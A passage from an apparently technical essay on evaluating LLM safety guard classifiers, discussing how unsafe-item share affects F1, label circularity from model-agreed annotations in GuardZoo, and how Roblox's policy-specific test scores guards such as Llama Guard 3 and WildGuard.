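For some guards, however, a difference in the share of unsafe items can explain much of the drop in F1. The published accuracy and F1 figures imply that about 60% of items in the first test are unsafe, compared with 15–24% in the second. If 20% of the held-out items are unsafe, Llama Guard 3's F1 would fall from 90 to about 70 even with the same error rates, which would account for most of its drop. Qwen3Guard 8B is an exception, because the same figures imply that it caught at most about 35% of the unsafe items in the held-out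 sources.

Merging the datasets removes only some of the circularity. A guard no longer gains from having learned one dataset's own policy, and holding out whole sources makes a shared generator less of a concern. But the same 15 categories and three models now shape both the training and test labels, even in the held-out sources. If all three models wrongly label a certain kind of joke as safe, nobody reviews those labels, so a guard learns the mistake in training and is marked correct for repeating it on the test.

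People decided only 38% of the labels in GuardZoo, which Mo and colleagues call human-annotated. The rest are labels on which three models agreed. These may well be accurate, since they probably cover the easier cases. Having people re-label a few hundred of them without seeing the models' answers would show how often the three models agree on a wrong label.

### When a shared taxonomy is legitimate

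A developer who will enforce a particular policy should train and test on that policy. Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*, make this case for the gaming platform Roblox, arguing that no single taxonomy suits every product. For example, dating content may be fine in an app for adults but not in one for children.

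They gave Roblox's policy to a language model, which wrote prompts for training. Other models wrote the responses and labelled them. For the test, people at Roblox wrote attacks themselves, and three policy experts labelled each response. The training data and the test therefore share a policy, but not the writer of the prompts or the labeller. The results were:

| Guard | F1 on Roblox's test |
|---|---|
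| Roblox Guard | 79.6% |
| GPT-4o | 66.3% |
| ShieldGemma 7B | 55.5% |
| WildGuard 7B | 15.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 3.5% |
| Roblox Guard without the synthetic data | 20.3% |

This is good evidence that the synthetic data helped the guard enforce Roblox's policy. Removing that data also cut the training set by about 45%, but F1 on BeaverTails fell by only 2 points, so losing the policy-specific examples probably matters more than having a smaller training set. The same result undermines the researchers' claim that the guard does well on this test without task-specific tuning.

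WildGuard's score of 15.1% may partly reflect a difference in policy, so it isn't enough to conclude that its training data is bad. A third of the violations in Roblox's test concern real-world sensitive events, political figures, profanity or directing users to other platforms, and many operators would allow such content. A guard that missed all of these, caught every other violation and raised no false alarms would have an F1 of about 80%, so the difference in policy could lower a good guard's score by 20 points. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard scored far lower than that, so they must also have missed many violations in other categories, perhaps because Roblox defines those more strictly too.

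To compare datasets fairly, a tester could score the guards separately on the harms that both policies prohibit and on those that only one prohibits. Low scores on the shared harms would point to a weakness in the data or the model. If a guard scored low only on the other harms, that would show it needs a different policy, and a developer shouldn't count that against the dataset.
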